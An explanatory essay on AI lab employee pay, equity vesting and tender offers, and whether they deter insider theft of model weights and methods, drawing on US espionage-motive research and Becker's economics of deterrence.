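# Pay, equity and financial motives for insider theft at AI labs

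## How are AI lab employees paid, and what could they steal?

Insider theft occurs when someone takes confidential material that their employer gave them access to. Defence contractors, chip makers and drug companies have dealt with it for decades, and it is now also a problem for companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Outside China, the best known of these are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company, Alphabet; Meta, which owns Facebook; and xAI, which Elon Musk founded.

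Many AI lab employees own shares worth millions of dollars, so they do not fit the familiar picture of someone who steals for money: an employee with a modest salary, a debt and a buyer with cash. Some of these shareholders can sell tomorrow, while others must wait a year, and the amount they would lose if dismissed ranges from almost nothing to a fortune. Some of their colleagues have much the same access but no shares at all. Whether high pay and equity weaken the financial motive to steal depends on details like these and on what there is to take.

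### What an insider could take

A trade secret is valuable confidential business information that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. AI labs' trade secrets include model weights, code, training methods and business plans.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model, given enough computers, without repeating the training that produced it. Labs mostly don't disclose the sizes of their best models, but a model with one trillion weights, at two bytes each, would take up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. That is far too much to memorize, since reciting one weight per second would take about 31,700 years. Weights can therefore leave a lab only as a file, over a network or on a device, which gives the lab some chance of noticing.

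Code includes the software that trains the models, spreads the work over thousands of chips and serves the models to customers. It is far smaller than the weights, and engineers copy pieces of it every day for their work, so an improper copy is harder to spot. A good engineer may also remember how a piece of code works and rewrite it elsewhere.

Training methods include which data to use and in what proportions, how to reward good answers, which settings keep a large training run from collapsing, and which promising ideas failed (often the most expensive knowledge to acquire). Some of this would take a long document to explain, but some fits in a sentence. A researcher who spent a year finding out that an approach does not work will still know that after leaving the lab. American law can treat memorised information as a trade secret, but it also lets employees take their general skill and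 experience to the next job, and the line between the two is vague.

Plans include launch dates, prices, chip orders and talks with customers or investors. They are short, easy to remember and soon out of date. The people who know them need not be technical, and an assistant who manages an executive's calendar may know a great deal.

Money works differently as a motive for taking weights than for taking methods, because weights are files and methods are ideas. An employee who wants to sell weights has to copy them, which no ordinary job change requires, and then find a buyer. An employee can transfer a method just by resigning and working somewhere else. Pay that persuades people to stay therefore protects methods even if it has no effect on anyone's honesty. The potential buyers also differ, since weights are useful to anyone with the hardware to run them, while a method is useful mainly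 to an organisation that already trains large models and has the staff to apply it.

### From grant to cash

Lab employees receive a cash salary and equity, a stake in the company that they may be unable to turn into cash for years.

Equity comes in several forms. A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a promise to deliver one share once the employee meets certain conditions, usually a period of service. A stock option is a right to buy one share at an exercise price set on the day of the award. The employee gains the difference if the share price rises above that price. If the share price falls below it, there is no gain from exercising the option, but an RSU would still deliver a share of some value. Aspiriant's *Planning for What Comes Next at Anthropic* (2026), a wealth adviser's guide for Anthropic staff, notes that employees may hold options, RSUs, shares or a combination, and that these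 can differ sharply in how they are taxed and how soon they can be sold.

For years OpenAI used its own form of compensation, the profit participation unit, which gave employees a claim on future profits instead of shares. It did this because its commercial arm sat beneath a non-profit and capped what investors could earn. Staff valued the units much like shares and sold them in the same way. OpenAI replaced the units with ordinary stock when it restructured in October 2025.

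Vesting is the schedule on which granted shares become the employee's to keep. An employee who leaves or is dismissed loses any unvested equity. Many schedules begin with a cliff, an initial period during which nothing vests.

Suppose a private AI company hires an engineer, Dana, on a salary of $300,000 and grants her 100,000 RSUs. The company values its shares at $20, so the grant is nominally worth $2 million. The units vest over four years with a one-year cliff, so 25,000 vest after twelve months and 6,250 every three months after that. After two and a half years the company holds a tender offer, an organised sale in which investors or the company buy employees' shares. Six months later it lists on the stock market. A lock-up then bars insiders from selling some or all of their shares for a period. Dana may sell 10% of her vested shares on the first day of trading and another 35% after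 the next annual results.

| Month | Event | Vested so far | Still unvested | Cash to Dana, before tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Award, at $20 a share | 0 | 100,000 | none |
| 12 | End of the cliff | 25,000 | 75,000 | none |
| 30 | Tender offer at $80; she sells 10,000 | 62,500 | 37,500 | $800,000 |
| 36 | Listing at $100; she sells 6,500 | 75,000 | 25,000 | $650,000 |
| 39 | Second release at $90; she sells 22,750 | 81,250 | 18,750 | $2,047,500 |

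On the morning of the listing Dana's remaining 90,000 units and shares are worth $9 million. Her equity has so far brought her $800,000 in cash, of which a high earner in California can owe close to half in tax. If the company dismissed her that day she would lose the 25,000 unvested units, worth $2.5 million. The vested shares would normally stay hers, lock-up or no lock-up, unless her contract had a clawback, a term that lets a company take back pay or shares already given. Her wealth, her cash and the amount she stands to lose are thus three very different numbers, and press estimates of what lab employees are "worth" nearly always correspond to the largest. (Many private companies also make RSUs wait for a listing or sale before they deliver any shares, so that staff do not owe tax on something they cannot sell. The table counts service alone.)

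Some AI labs have been shortening or removing the vesting cliff. OpenAI told staff in December 2025 that it was ending its requirement of six months' work before equity vests, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025), which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report based on unnamed people. OpenAI had already cut the period in April from the industry's usual twelve months, and xAI made a similar change that summer. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's applications chief, told staff that the aim was to encourage new employees to take risks. The change also means that new employees who leave early forfeit less equity. If Dana were dismissed after eleven months, she would lose all 100,000 units under the twelve-month rule, but about 77,000 if they vested monthly from the start.

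### What the labs pay

The labs do not publish total pay by role. California law requires employers to include a salary range in job advertisements, but this does not cover equity, which may be most of the package at these companies. The public information consists of advertised salaries, company-wide averages and a few very large individual deals.

*OpenAI Share Sale Makes Hundreds of Employees Multi-Millionaires*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that technical roles at OpenAI pay annual salaries above $500,000, plus stock awards that exceed those at other large technology companies. The salary figure does not distinguish senior research scientists from engineers who maintain the training systems, although the engineers may have more direct access to the model weights.

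Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on employee compensation in the third quarter of 2026. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, calculates that this averages $106,920 per employee per month, or nearly $1.3 million a year. This figure is an accounting cost, not a measure of typical pay, and a few very large awards can raise the average. It matches the total divided by the roughly 5,300 people on the payroll at the end of September. If the company was hiring during the quarter, as fast-growing companies do, the true average cost was somewhat higher.

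Salaries are more ordinary further down the scale, but even administrative staff who joined Anthropic early could gain a lot from equity. 凤凰网's *Anthropic即将上市* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters report, describes a 2024 advertisement for an administrative job at Anthropic managing executives' schedules, coordinating meetings and processing expenses. The salary was $140,000 to $190,000, and the advertisement called equity an important part of total pay. Options still unexercised at the end of 2023 had an average exercise price of $0.52, and Anthropic sold its shares to the public in November 2026 at $83, about 160 times as much. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, received 14 million options in 2024 at $1.30 each, worth close to $1 billion before tax at the price range Anthropic proposed before the offering.

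When employees joined can therefore matter more than what job they do. Andrew Benson, who runs Hill, a firm that estimates private shareholdings, said in the same account that early junior hires may end up with more than executives who arrived shortly before the listing. This makes it harder to judge risk by job title, since two people with identical access might hold $50 million and $500,000 in equity.

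There is even less public information about pay at the other three companies, and most of it concerns a few publicised packages. The most extreme is Meta's reported offer of more than $1 billion to a single researcher, who, as Kabir notes, left in September 2026 after one year. Such a sum normally vests over several years, so someone who leaves after one would forfeit much of it. Readers can also infer almost nothing from it about the pay of an engineer who keeps Meta's data centres running. Alphabet and Meta report pay for their workforces as a whole, so those figures combine AI researchers with all other staff, from advertising sales to legal.

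The form of their equity sets employees of Google DeepMind and Meta apart. Their parent companies have traded on the stock market for years, so employees can sell their shares without a tender offer once their RSUs vest, except during short trading bans around financial results. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in early 2026 and listed in June, which gave xAI's staff access to a public market too.

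Most of this does not apply to contractors. Labs and their suppliers use outside workers to rate model answers, guard buildings, test security and maintain computer systems, and these workers commonly receive an hourly or daily rate and no shares. There are exceptions, since Anthropic's lock-up terms cover consultants as well as employees. But an outside systems administrator with broad permissions may have access to as much as a researcher does, for a fraction of the pay, and averages based on the company's own payroll don't include that person.

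### When the shares became money

OpenAI's staff have been able to turn their stock into cash through a series of sales. In late 2024 the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to buy up to $1.6 billion of stock from them at $210 a share, which valued the company at $157 billion. Goldman (2024), in *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees are about to get a huge*, reports that about 400 current and former employees qualified, at a company that then employed more than 2,000. They had to have received their stock more than two years earlier, and each could sell at most $10 million. If they offered more than SoftBank would buy, current staff had priority, but former staff could still sell at least $2 million. Earlier sales had made it harder for former employees to take part and had penalised those who joined competitors. OpenAI dropped that approach in June 2024 after criticism.

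The sale of October 2025 was four times as large. More than 600 people sold $6.6 billion of stock, an average of close to $11 million each, with a limit of $30 million per person. About 75 people sold the maximum, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. They took roughly $2.25 billion, a third of the total, and the other 525 or so averaged about $8 million. These are the most reliable figures on lab wealth because they are based on what buyers actually paid. They cover only a minority of employees, though, and the two-year wait still excluded anyone who had joined more recently, however large their grant.

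Anthropic followed in February 2026. *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) described a plan to let some staff sell shares while the company raised new money. Three weeks later, *Anthropic offers staff $6B share sale at staggering $350B valuation* (Gülen, 2026) reported that the company had opened the sale, worth up to $6 billion, to current and former employees. The sale valued Anthropic at about a quarter of its stock market value nine months later.

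Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026 was the largest event of this kind so far. The company sold its shares at $83; they opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17. According to Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, company filings showed employees held about 1.8 billion options, with an average exercise price of $2.91, and more than 1.1 billion other share awards. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, values the staff's combined holding at $232 billion at the offer price, an average of about $44 million for each of the 5,300 employees.

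Nobody outside the company knows how that wealth is distributed, and the estimates conflict. Cameron, citing Hill, reports that up to 2,800 employees have more than $10 million each. 凤凰网 attributes to Sacra, another research firm, a count of about 2,800 current and former employees with at least $1 million in equity already earned. Sacra's threshold is ten times lower for the same head count, though its restriction to earned equity may explain part of the gap. The estimates are closer at the very top, where Hill counts about 600 people with $100 million or more and the broadcaster CNBC counts at least 400. Reuters could not verify the models behind such figures. Another reason the $44 million average is a poor guide to the typical employee is that it divides the whole sum among current staff, although former employees probably hold some of it.

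Most of this wealth is still on paper. Under the terms of the listing, non-founder staff could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first trading day and can sell up to another 35% after the company reports its 2026 results early in 2027. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) says the first release was capped for non-founder directors, officers, current and former employees and consultants as a group. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) puts that release at 315 million shares, worth about $31 billion at the first day's closing price, and notes that the number sold is not yet known. Other restricted shares become available for sale on 15 December, 5 January, 19 January and 2 February. A further 1.7 billion shares leave the lock-up after the annual results, and smaller releases follow each later earnings report until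 no shares are restricted.

As of early December 2026, an Anthropic employee who took no part in the February sale can have sold at most about a tenth of their stock. The value of the rest moves with the share price, which fell 9%, to $88.30, on the second day of trading. The lock-up and the vesting schedule run separately. Shares that have vested but remain under lock-up belong to the employee, who will keep them after resigning or, ordinarily, after being dismissed. Only the unvested shares depend on the employee's good standing with the company, and public estimates seldom separate vested from unvested shares.

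The company's managers have worried about how all this affects staff, though for reasons other than theft. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has reportedly feared that sudden wealth could distract employees from the company's mission, according to Kanchwala's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*. On the day of the listing, Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the possibility that employees would leave. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out a special class of stock, Class E, for employees other than the co-founders. These shares carry votes on a few matters but no economic rights, so they don't add to anyone's wealth.

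OpenAI's shares are not yet publicly traded. Earlier in 2026 the company was moving towards a listing before the end of the year, but by late October Parekh (2026), in the industry newsletter *AI*, put the listing in 2027. Until then, employees who want cash for their shares depend on the next tender offer and the company's rules about who may take part.

### Four motives and two claims

"Money" covers several different reasons for stealing, and pay does not act on all of them in the same way.

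Someone motivated by need lacks money for something pressing, such as a debt, a medical bill or a relative's emergency. A lab salary relieves most ordinary need, but an employee can still hold valuable shares and have little cash, or spend in anticipation of a share sale that the company then postpones.

Enrichment is the motive of someone who already has enough money but wants more, and it has no obvious limit. Not everyone with large holdings has this motive. Some of the sellers at OpenAI in 2025 put shares into charitable funds, and Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity.

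An employee motivated by career advancement takes material to win a better job or to do well in it. The reward is a salary, a title and a new grant of equity, perhaps with no payment for the material itself, in which case an investigator would find no bribe. An offer from a rival or a plan to found a company may prompt the theft. Existing wealth does little to satisfy an employee who wants to lead a laboratory.

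Protection of existing wealth is the least familiar of the four, and it can either discourage theft or encourage it. An employee with $2.5 million unvested has a reason to stay honest. But the same employee may copy files as insurance for a dispute if they expect to be dismissed or are convinced that the company is about to cheat them of their shares. Someone with a fortune and something to hide can also be a target for blackmail, in which case they would be acting to avoid a loss rather than to make money.

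Employees with large equity holdings plausibly cannot be bought cheaply. A bribe of $100,000 might tempt someone who earns $60,000 a year, but it is less than 0.25% of the average equity holding at Anthropic. The argument is much weaker for contractors, recent recruits and assistants who joined too late for cheap options, and whoever is paying for the theft can choose whom to approach.

The other claim is that the value of the secrets exceeds any salary. Anthropic's 13.4 billion shares were worth about $1.3 trillion at the close of the first day of trading. If one stolen secret were worth 1% of that to a competitor, its value would be $13 billion, or about 300 times the average employee's holding. This comparison overstates what a thief could gain, because a company's market value also reflects its customers, chip contracts and staff, none of which come with a copy of the weights. A newer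 model may also surpass the stolen one within months. And a thief receives only what a buyer will pay, which may be very little if the buyer doubts that the secrets are what the thief claims or knows that no one else will buy them.

Both claims can be true. An employee with $44 million might readily refuse $1 million but hesitate at $200 million. Higher pay can raise the sum needed to tempt such an employee, but it doesn't determine whether anyone can and will offer that much, or whether money is the employee's motive at all.

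## How often have spies acted for money?

Known thefts from AI labs are still too few to sort by motive. There is a much longer record of spies who gave away secrets their employers had trusted them with, and American researchers have spent more than thirty years trying to work out how many did it for money.

Most of the research on American spies' motives comes from the US Department of Defense's Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC). It keeps a database of Americans who spied against their own country or tried to, and its reports have not always agreed about money. *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II* (Wood and Wiskoff, 1992) counted 117 people and found that money had become the major motive. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) covered 150 people and reached much the same conclusion.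 *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2008) covered 173 and concluded that money was no longer the primary motive among those who had begun spying since 1990. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covered 209 and found that money was again the leading motive, but only narrowly.

### How the researchers assign a motive

The database draws mostly on newspapers, magazines, biographies and court papers. It includes convicted spies, as well as people who defected, killed themselves or plea-bargained to a lesser charge, if the evidence of spying was clear. Some were spouses, friends or couriers of someone with access, rather than insiders themselves.

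Coders choose from seven motives for each spy. Three are money, coercion and thrills. Divided loyalties means attachment to another country or cause that the spy puts before the United States. Disgruntlement is resentment, usually over treatment at work, and ingratiation is the wish to please someone, such as a lover or friend. Recognition is the desire for esteem and reward, including a better job. If a spy had several motives, the coders rank them, and Herbig admits that the ranking is subjective.

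The case of Gregg Bergersen, a weapons analyst at the Pentagon, shows how hard it can be to rank a spy's motives. Bergersen passed secrets to Tai Shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman who was working for China but let him believe that the material was going to Taiwan. Kuo gave him cash, paid for his gambling in Las Vegas and raised the possibility of a partnership in a defence consulting firm. Bergersen denied that he had acted for money and blamed addictions to alcohol and gambling. Herbig still ranks money first, followed by the wish to please a generous friend and, perhaps equally important, the hope of recognition and a better career. A researcher who thought the promised partnership mattered more than the cash would have classified him under a different main motive.

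### How many acted for money

The 2017 report divides the spies by when they began. The percentages below are shares of the people in each period.

| Began spying | People | Money the only motive | Money the only or main motive | Money among the motives | Divided loyalties the only or main motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 68 | 20 (29%) | 30 (44%) | 41 (60%) | 15 (22%) |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 26 (35%) | 47 (64%) | 58 (78%) | 13 (18%) |
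| 1990–2015 | 67 | 7 (10%) | 25 (37%) | 37 (55%) | 24 (36%) |

Over the whole period, money was the main motive for 102 of the 209 spies (49%) and played some part for 136 (65%). The 65% is a rough upper limit on the share of cases that higher pay could have prevented, because it includes people who had other reasons to spy and people whom no salary would have satisfied.

Two other figures from these reports are easy to misread. The 28% given for money since 1990 in the summary of the 2017 report is money's share of all the motives the coders recorded, so a spy with three motives counts three times. The 2008 report's figure of 7% for people who spied solely for money is one person out of the 14 in that period who had a single motive. It excludes the other 23 spies, including nine who had several motives but for whom money came first.

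### Why money's share fell

In the 1980s, a wave of young American servicemen tried to sell secrets, often with little idea of how to do it. One sailor, Michael Tobias, telephoned the US Secret Service and tried to sell back the code cards he had stolen, apparently assuming from its name that the agency dealt in secrets. Of the 150 spies Herbig and Wiskoff studied, the authorities caught 39 before they could pass anything on. Three-quarters of these failed attempts were in the 1980s, and money was among the motives in 34 of the 39. Much of the later fall in the share of spies motivated by money is therefore a return to normal after this wave of amateurs.

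The main buyer of secrets, the Soviet bloc, also disappeared. Before 1980, 83% of attempts to pass on information were aimed at the Soviet Union or its Eastern European allies, but since 1990 only 13% have been. The Soviet intelligence services had paid cash for decades, and their embassies were an obvious place for a stranger to offer secrets. Some of the countries that took their place, Cuba above all, attracted spies who believed in their cause. Walter Kendall Myers, a State Department official, and his wife Gwendolyn spied for Cuba for three decades and took no money for it.

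Herbig gives three reasons for the rise of divided loyalties. Travel and the internet made it easier to keep up ties abroad, more people with such ties held jobs with access to secrets, and the researchers counted more kinds of offence. Almost all the earlier cases were classic espionage, in which someone passes defence secrets to a foreign government, compared with only 78% of cases since 1990. The rest of the recent cases are leaks to the press, breaches of export controls, work as an undeclared foreign agent and economic espionage. People who leak to newspapers seldom expect a fee, so counting them as spies lowers the share of spies who acted for money, even if nothing else has changed.

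Immigration only partly explains divided loyalties. Of the 30 people since 1990 who had them among their motives, 13 were born in the United States.

The periods differ in length, so it also helps to count cases per year. Almost five people a year began spying mainly for money in the 1980s, compared with about one a year after 1990, which is roughly the rate of the early Cold War. The number who began spying mainly from divided loyalties also fell, from 1.3 a year in the 1980s to 0.9 a year after 1990. On the figures so far, their share doubled because the number spying for money fell much more sharply. The count of spies with divided loyalties after 1990 may still rise, since some spies come to light decades after they begin.

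The fall is also less steep than it looked in 2008. The post-1990 group then had 37 people, of whom 10 had acted mainly for money and 17 mainly out of divided loyalties. By 2017 the group had grown to 67, with money the main motive for 25 and divided loyalties for 24. Money was therefore the main motive for half of the net increase. In groups this small, a few cases discovered late can change which motive is most common.

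### What the spies received

Most got nothing. The 2017 report has payment figures for 172 people, of whom 94 received no money at all. About half of the 94 were caught before they could deliver, and another quarter had acted out of conviction and did not ask to be paid. The unpaid share rose from 35% among those who began before 1980 to 60% in the 1980s and 68% since. (The 2008 report had put the last figure at 81%, with payment data on only 27 people.)

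Of the 78 who received money, 60 got less than $100,000. Another 14 got between $100,000 and $1 million, and four got more: Walker, the CIA employees Larry Wu-tai Chin and Aldrich Ames, and Clyde Conrad, an army sergeant in Germany. All four started spying before 1990. These sums are not adjusted for inflation, and many are the government's best guess at what it could prove in court.

The price spies received often had little to do with the value of the secret. William Kampiles, a 23-year-old CIA trainee, resigned in 1977 after a poor evaluation and took with him the manual for the KH-11, then the most advanced American spy satellite. He sold it to a Soviet officer in Greece for $3,000. Low prices like this suggest that sellers did not know what their material was worth to the buyer, or were in no position to bargain. A lab cannot use these prices to estimate how much someone would offer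 for model weights, but they are a reason to doubt that it takes a very large offer to get someone to steal something very valuable.

A payment also doesn't prove that the spy acted for money. Herbig and Wiskoff report that intelligence services urge their officers to get a new spy to accept money as soon as possible, even if the spy claims not to care about it, because money is pleasant and people come to depend on it. Chin appears to have begun working for the Chinese Communists as an idealistic student in the 1940s. He then spent decades at the CIA, invested his payments in property and grew rich. Seventeen people in the 2002 database admitted that they started spying for another reason and continued for the money.

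### Need and greed

The PERSEREC researchers also tried to separate need from enrichment. The 2002 database included 84 people who had spied mainly for money, and the researchers found financial details for 64 of them. Half of those 64 cases involved debt, and about a fifth involved greed. In the larger 2017 database, 68 of the 209 spies, about a third, reportedly had trouble with debt in the months before they began. Acquaintances described 36 as greedy or eager for money, and for 16 an immediate financial crisis seems to have set off the spying. The 2008 report found only two cases of bankruptcy in each period.

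Some of the debtors were in ordinary financial difficulty. Richard Miller, the first FBI agent charged with espionage, was struggling to pay the mortgage on a house he shared with his wife and eight children. Others had got into trouble by overspending. Bruce Ott, an airman who tried to sell documents to the Soviet consulate in San Francisco in 1986, bounced cheques and overused his credit cards, and his creditors had already taken his car. His motive is hard to classify as need or greed, because he needed the money as a result of spending more than he had, and a higher salary might only have allowed him to borrow more.

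Aldrich Ames was a CIA counterintelligence officer who had run into debt after a divorce. In 1985 he approached the Soviet Union and asked for $50,000, which was about what he thought he owed. The Soviets paid, and Ames went on spying until his arrest in 1994. He bought a house for $540,000 in cash and drove a Jaguar to work. The Soviets paid him more than $1 million in total, so his debts can explain only the first payment.

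Ames later said, in a remark Herbig quotes, that he spied for the money, but less for what it could buy than as a sign of his worth: "It said Rick Ames was not a failure." If this was true, clearing his debts in 1985 might have removed the immediate pressure to spy but not the underlying motive. He may also have preferred, in hindsight, to blame a wounded sense of worth rather than a taste for luxuries like his Jaguars.

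By contrast, Herbig and Wiskoff mention no debts in their account of Ronald Hoffman, a rocket scientist at the private contractor Science Applications. He helped develop programs there that analysed how rocket exhaust would affect satellites. In 1986 he started a side company and began selling versions of the classified research to Japanese firms, which paid him more than $600,000. Herbig and Wiskoff class his motive as greed, but he had also complained that his employer never paid him what he was worth, a complaint about fairness as much as money. Of all the spies they describe, he is probably the closest to an employee of an AI lab, because he was a well-qualified engineer at a private company who sold its technical work to other companies.

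### When money stands for something else

Trainers and journalists usually sum up the motives for spying as MICE (money, ideology, compromise and ego). *The Psychology of Espionage* (Charney and Irvin, 2016) traces the scheme to Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected to the United States in 1979. Compromise means blackmail or other coercion. Levchenko used ego mainly to mean a taste for challenge and adventure, though later writers have extended it to include vanity and resentment.

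Charney and Irvin object that MICE is based on common sense rather than research, and that its categories are so broad that an investigator can make almost any case fit one of them. An investigator who explains Ames by greed, for example, stops asking questions too early. They also point out that everything except coercion could count as ego, since people use both money and ideology to express what they think of themselves. MICE has another drawback for anyone studying pay, because it puts an employee with a sick child in the same category as one who wants a yacht, and it has no category for careers. PERSEREC's recognition category comes closer to covering careers. Recognition was a motive for only two spies who began before 1980 but for 18 who began since 1990, more than a quarter of the later group. The coders judged it the main motive for just one of the 18.

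Project Slammer, a study by the US intelligence agencies, began with 30 imprisoned spies who agreed to long interviews and psychological tests. Its staff also interviewed people who had known them. According to Charney and Irvin, its 1990 interim report found that the spies tended to think of themselves as special and deserving, and to feel badly served by their situation. They saw spying as the only way out, or the easiest, and told themselves that it had no real victims. They did not think of themselves as traitors. Most had not considered espionage until they were in a position of trust, so for most of them even a perfect background check at hiring would have found no plan to spy. A CIA paper on the psychology of espionage similarly describes a personality problem, such as a sense of entitlement, combined with an acute personal crisis to which spying looks like a logical answer.

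David Charney, a psychiatrist, goes furthest in playing down money. He got to know three spies while working on their defence teams: Robert Hanssen and Earl Pitts of the FBI, and Brian Regan, an air force intelligence analyst. He concluded that the decision to spy grows out of "an intolerable sense of personal failure, as privately defined by that person". According to NOIR4USA, a website that promotes his ideas, the failure may be a missed promotion, a bad marriage or money trouble, and other people may regard it as a minor setback. Some men in that state drink or kill themselves, and others spy, finding relief in a secret success. In *Dr Charney Interviewed About NOIR in Psychology Today*, which the same site reproduces, he says that most insider spies do not act primarily for money, and turn their self-loathing against the agency that employs them. He refers to men deliberately, estimating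 in CBS News' *Insider threat expert David Charney on why people spy* that they make up roughly 95% of spies.

The histories of his patients do fit. Pitts joined the FBI in 1983, and in 1987 it transferred him to New York, where he struggled to live on his salary. He commuted two hours each way, borrowed from his parents and ran up credit card debt. Within six months he had decided to spy for the KGB, and over the next five years he took about $200,000. A researcher coding the case from bank records alone would list his motive as money. But Pitts told a reporter that he had been angry all the time and had wanted to hurt the FBI. Herbig uses him as her example of disgruntlement, though she notes that his anger and his need for money were impossible to separate.

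Regan had more than $50,000 of credit card debt when he drafted letters to Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi, offering satellite intelligence for $13 million. In them, he complained that he would receive a small pension after twenty years in the air force, while film stars and athletes made millions. He buried about 20,000 pages of documents, along with other material, in state parks and was never paid for them. His debts explain only a small fraction of the price he asked. Comparing himself with film stars may explain more of it. People at any income can make such comparisons, and an employee at an AI lab may envy a colleague who joined a year earlier.

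There are good reasons not to accept Charney's theory fully. He drew on only three men, all of whom worked in security or intelligence, had grievances about their careers and volunteered to spy. A prisoner talking to a psychiatrist on his own defence team also has good reason to attribute his actions to pain rather than greed. The theory is hard to refute too, because nearly everyone has failed at something by their own standards. A more modest claim is still plausible, which is that spies often expressed a grievance by seeking money. An employer who sees only the debt may therefore pay it off without addressing the grievance.

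### Who is missing from the record

The database contains only spies whom the authorities identified and whose cases became public, which probably exaggerates the role of money. Someone who sells secrets has to find a buyer, often by approaching an embassy that the FBI is watching, and may then spend the proceeds where colleagues can see. The 2017 report found unexplained affluence in 44 of its 209 cases. A spy who works for a cause and takes no payment has no proceeds to spend. The 2002 figures also suggest that the role of money is exaggerated, since money was among the motives of 87% of those whom the authorities stopped at the first attempt, but of only 63% of those who succeeded in passing something on. If the spies who were never caught resemble the successful ones, the true share is nearer to 63%, or below it. But sellers who hide their money well will also be missing from the database,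 and nobody knows how many there are.

The record also depends on which suspects the government chose to prosecute. From 1954 until 1976 a secret agreement let the CIA decide whether to refer its own suspects to the Justice Department, and few such cases came to light. In 1977 the Carter administration began to favour prosecution, and new laws made it easier to hold a trial without revealing secrets. Herbig and Wiskoff regard these policy changes as the main reason for the apparent peaks and troughs in American spying. The changes also affect the figures on money, because members of the armed forces, whom the government did prosecute in the early decades, were more likely than civilians to spy for money.

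The recorded motives come largely from press reports, indictments and what the spies said after their arrest. Statements in court may understate or exaggerate greed, depending on whether they come from the defendant or the prosecutor. Reporters also write much less about obscure spies than famous ones, so the database misses any debt or divorce that nobody wrote about.

The lack of a comparison group is a more serious problem. The PERSEREC reports show that a third of the spies had trouble with debt, but not how many of their colleagues did. Suppose an agency has 100,000 employees, nine of whom are spies, and three of the nine are in debt. If 10,000 employees are in debt, the rate of spying is one in 3,333 among debtors and one in 15,000 among everyone else, so debtors are four and a half times as likely to spy. If 33,000 employees are in debt, the two rates are almost equal, and knowing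 who is in debt doesn't help the agency find spies. Even if only 10,000 are in debt, 9,997 of them are innocent, which is why Herbig warns that the criteria the government uses to vet its staff, including debt, cannot predict who will become a spy.

The four reports also don't show whether better-paid employees spy less. That would require comparing the salaries of spies with those of colleagues who had the same access but did not spy, and none of the reports includes these salaries.

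### From civil servants to shareholders

The people in the database mostly lived on military pay, government salaries or contractors' wages. The closest match to the staff of an AI lab is the group that began spying after 1990. Three-quarters of them were civilians, half were 40 or older, and about a third of those whose education was known had a postgraduate degree. Money was the main motive for 37% of this group and at least part of the motive for 55%. It was a less common motive than in the 1980s, but still too common for a lab to ignore.

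Money motivated military spies more often than civilian ones, which hints that pay matters. In the 2002 database, money was among the motives of 59 of the 73 military spies (81%) and 45 of the 77 civilians (58%). The gap was much wider among spies with only one motive, which was money for 38 of 49 in the military and 9 of 35 civilians. Herbig and Wiskoff conclude that people who are underpaid, or think they are, may try to make money from their access. But the military spies were also much younger (a median age of 25, against 39) and less educated, and they had different secrets to sell, so the gap may have had little to do with pay.

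Some of these findings should apply to AI labs better than others. Debts like Miller's should be less common on a lab salary, though some staff may still have them. Higher income does not obviously reduce divided loyalties or resentment, because resentment depends on what people think they deserve. Outside contractors with broad access and no equity are in much the same position as the people PERSEREC studied, so the old figures may be a fair guide for them.

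The cases described here cannot show whether the risk of forfeiting millions of dollars in unvested shares would deter someone from spying, because none of them involves a person who faced that loss if caught. Even the four best-paid spies in the database received sums that were small compared with the average Anthropic employee's $44 million in shares and options. Most of the others had a salary and a pension to lose, though Regan thought his pension was poor and complained about it to Saddam Hussein.

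## When should pay and unvested equity deter theft?

Economists have studied deterrence in theory by working out what someone who cared only about money would do. For such a person, the deterrent effect of pay depends on both its size and the likelihood of being caught. The same package might outweigh a $6 million payment for a stolen secret if the company is likely to catch the thief, but fail to outweigh a $1 million payment if it is unlikely to.

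### Pay as a deposit

The theory starts with the economist Gary Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), first published in 1968. Becker assumes that people commit an offence if its expected utility exceeds what they could get by using their time and resources in some other way. Expected utility is the average of what the possible outcomes are worth to a person, weighted by their probabilities. In his account, criminals face different benefits and costs from other people but don't need unusual motives. A higher chance of conviction, a harsher punishment and a better income from legal work should each reduce the number of offences.

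Becker had punishment by police and courts in mind, but an employer can also punish people by ending their pay. *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) applies the same reasoning to police officers, auditors and other officials who might take bribes. *Corruption Lecture*, Olken's slides for an MIT course, summarizes their model. An official who earns a wage *w*, and could earn *v* elsewhere, is offered a bribe *b*. If the official accepts, the authorities find out with probability *p*, and the official loses both the bribe and the job and falls back on *v*. Otherwise the official keeps the wage and the bribe. Taking and refusing the bribe are equally attractive when *w* − *v* = *b*(1 − *p*)/*p*. For a bribe of $10,000 and a one-in-five chance of detection, the job has to pay $40,000 more than the alternative.

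Premiums like that are expensive, so Becker and Stigler suggested charging the official an entry fee equal to the premium. The official would earn the fee back by staying honest, and the employer would end up paying no more than the market wage. The fee is a forfeitable bond, meaning pay or wealth that an employee loses if caught in misconduct.

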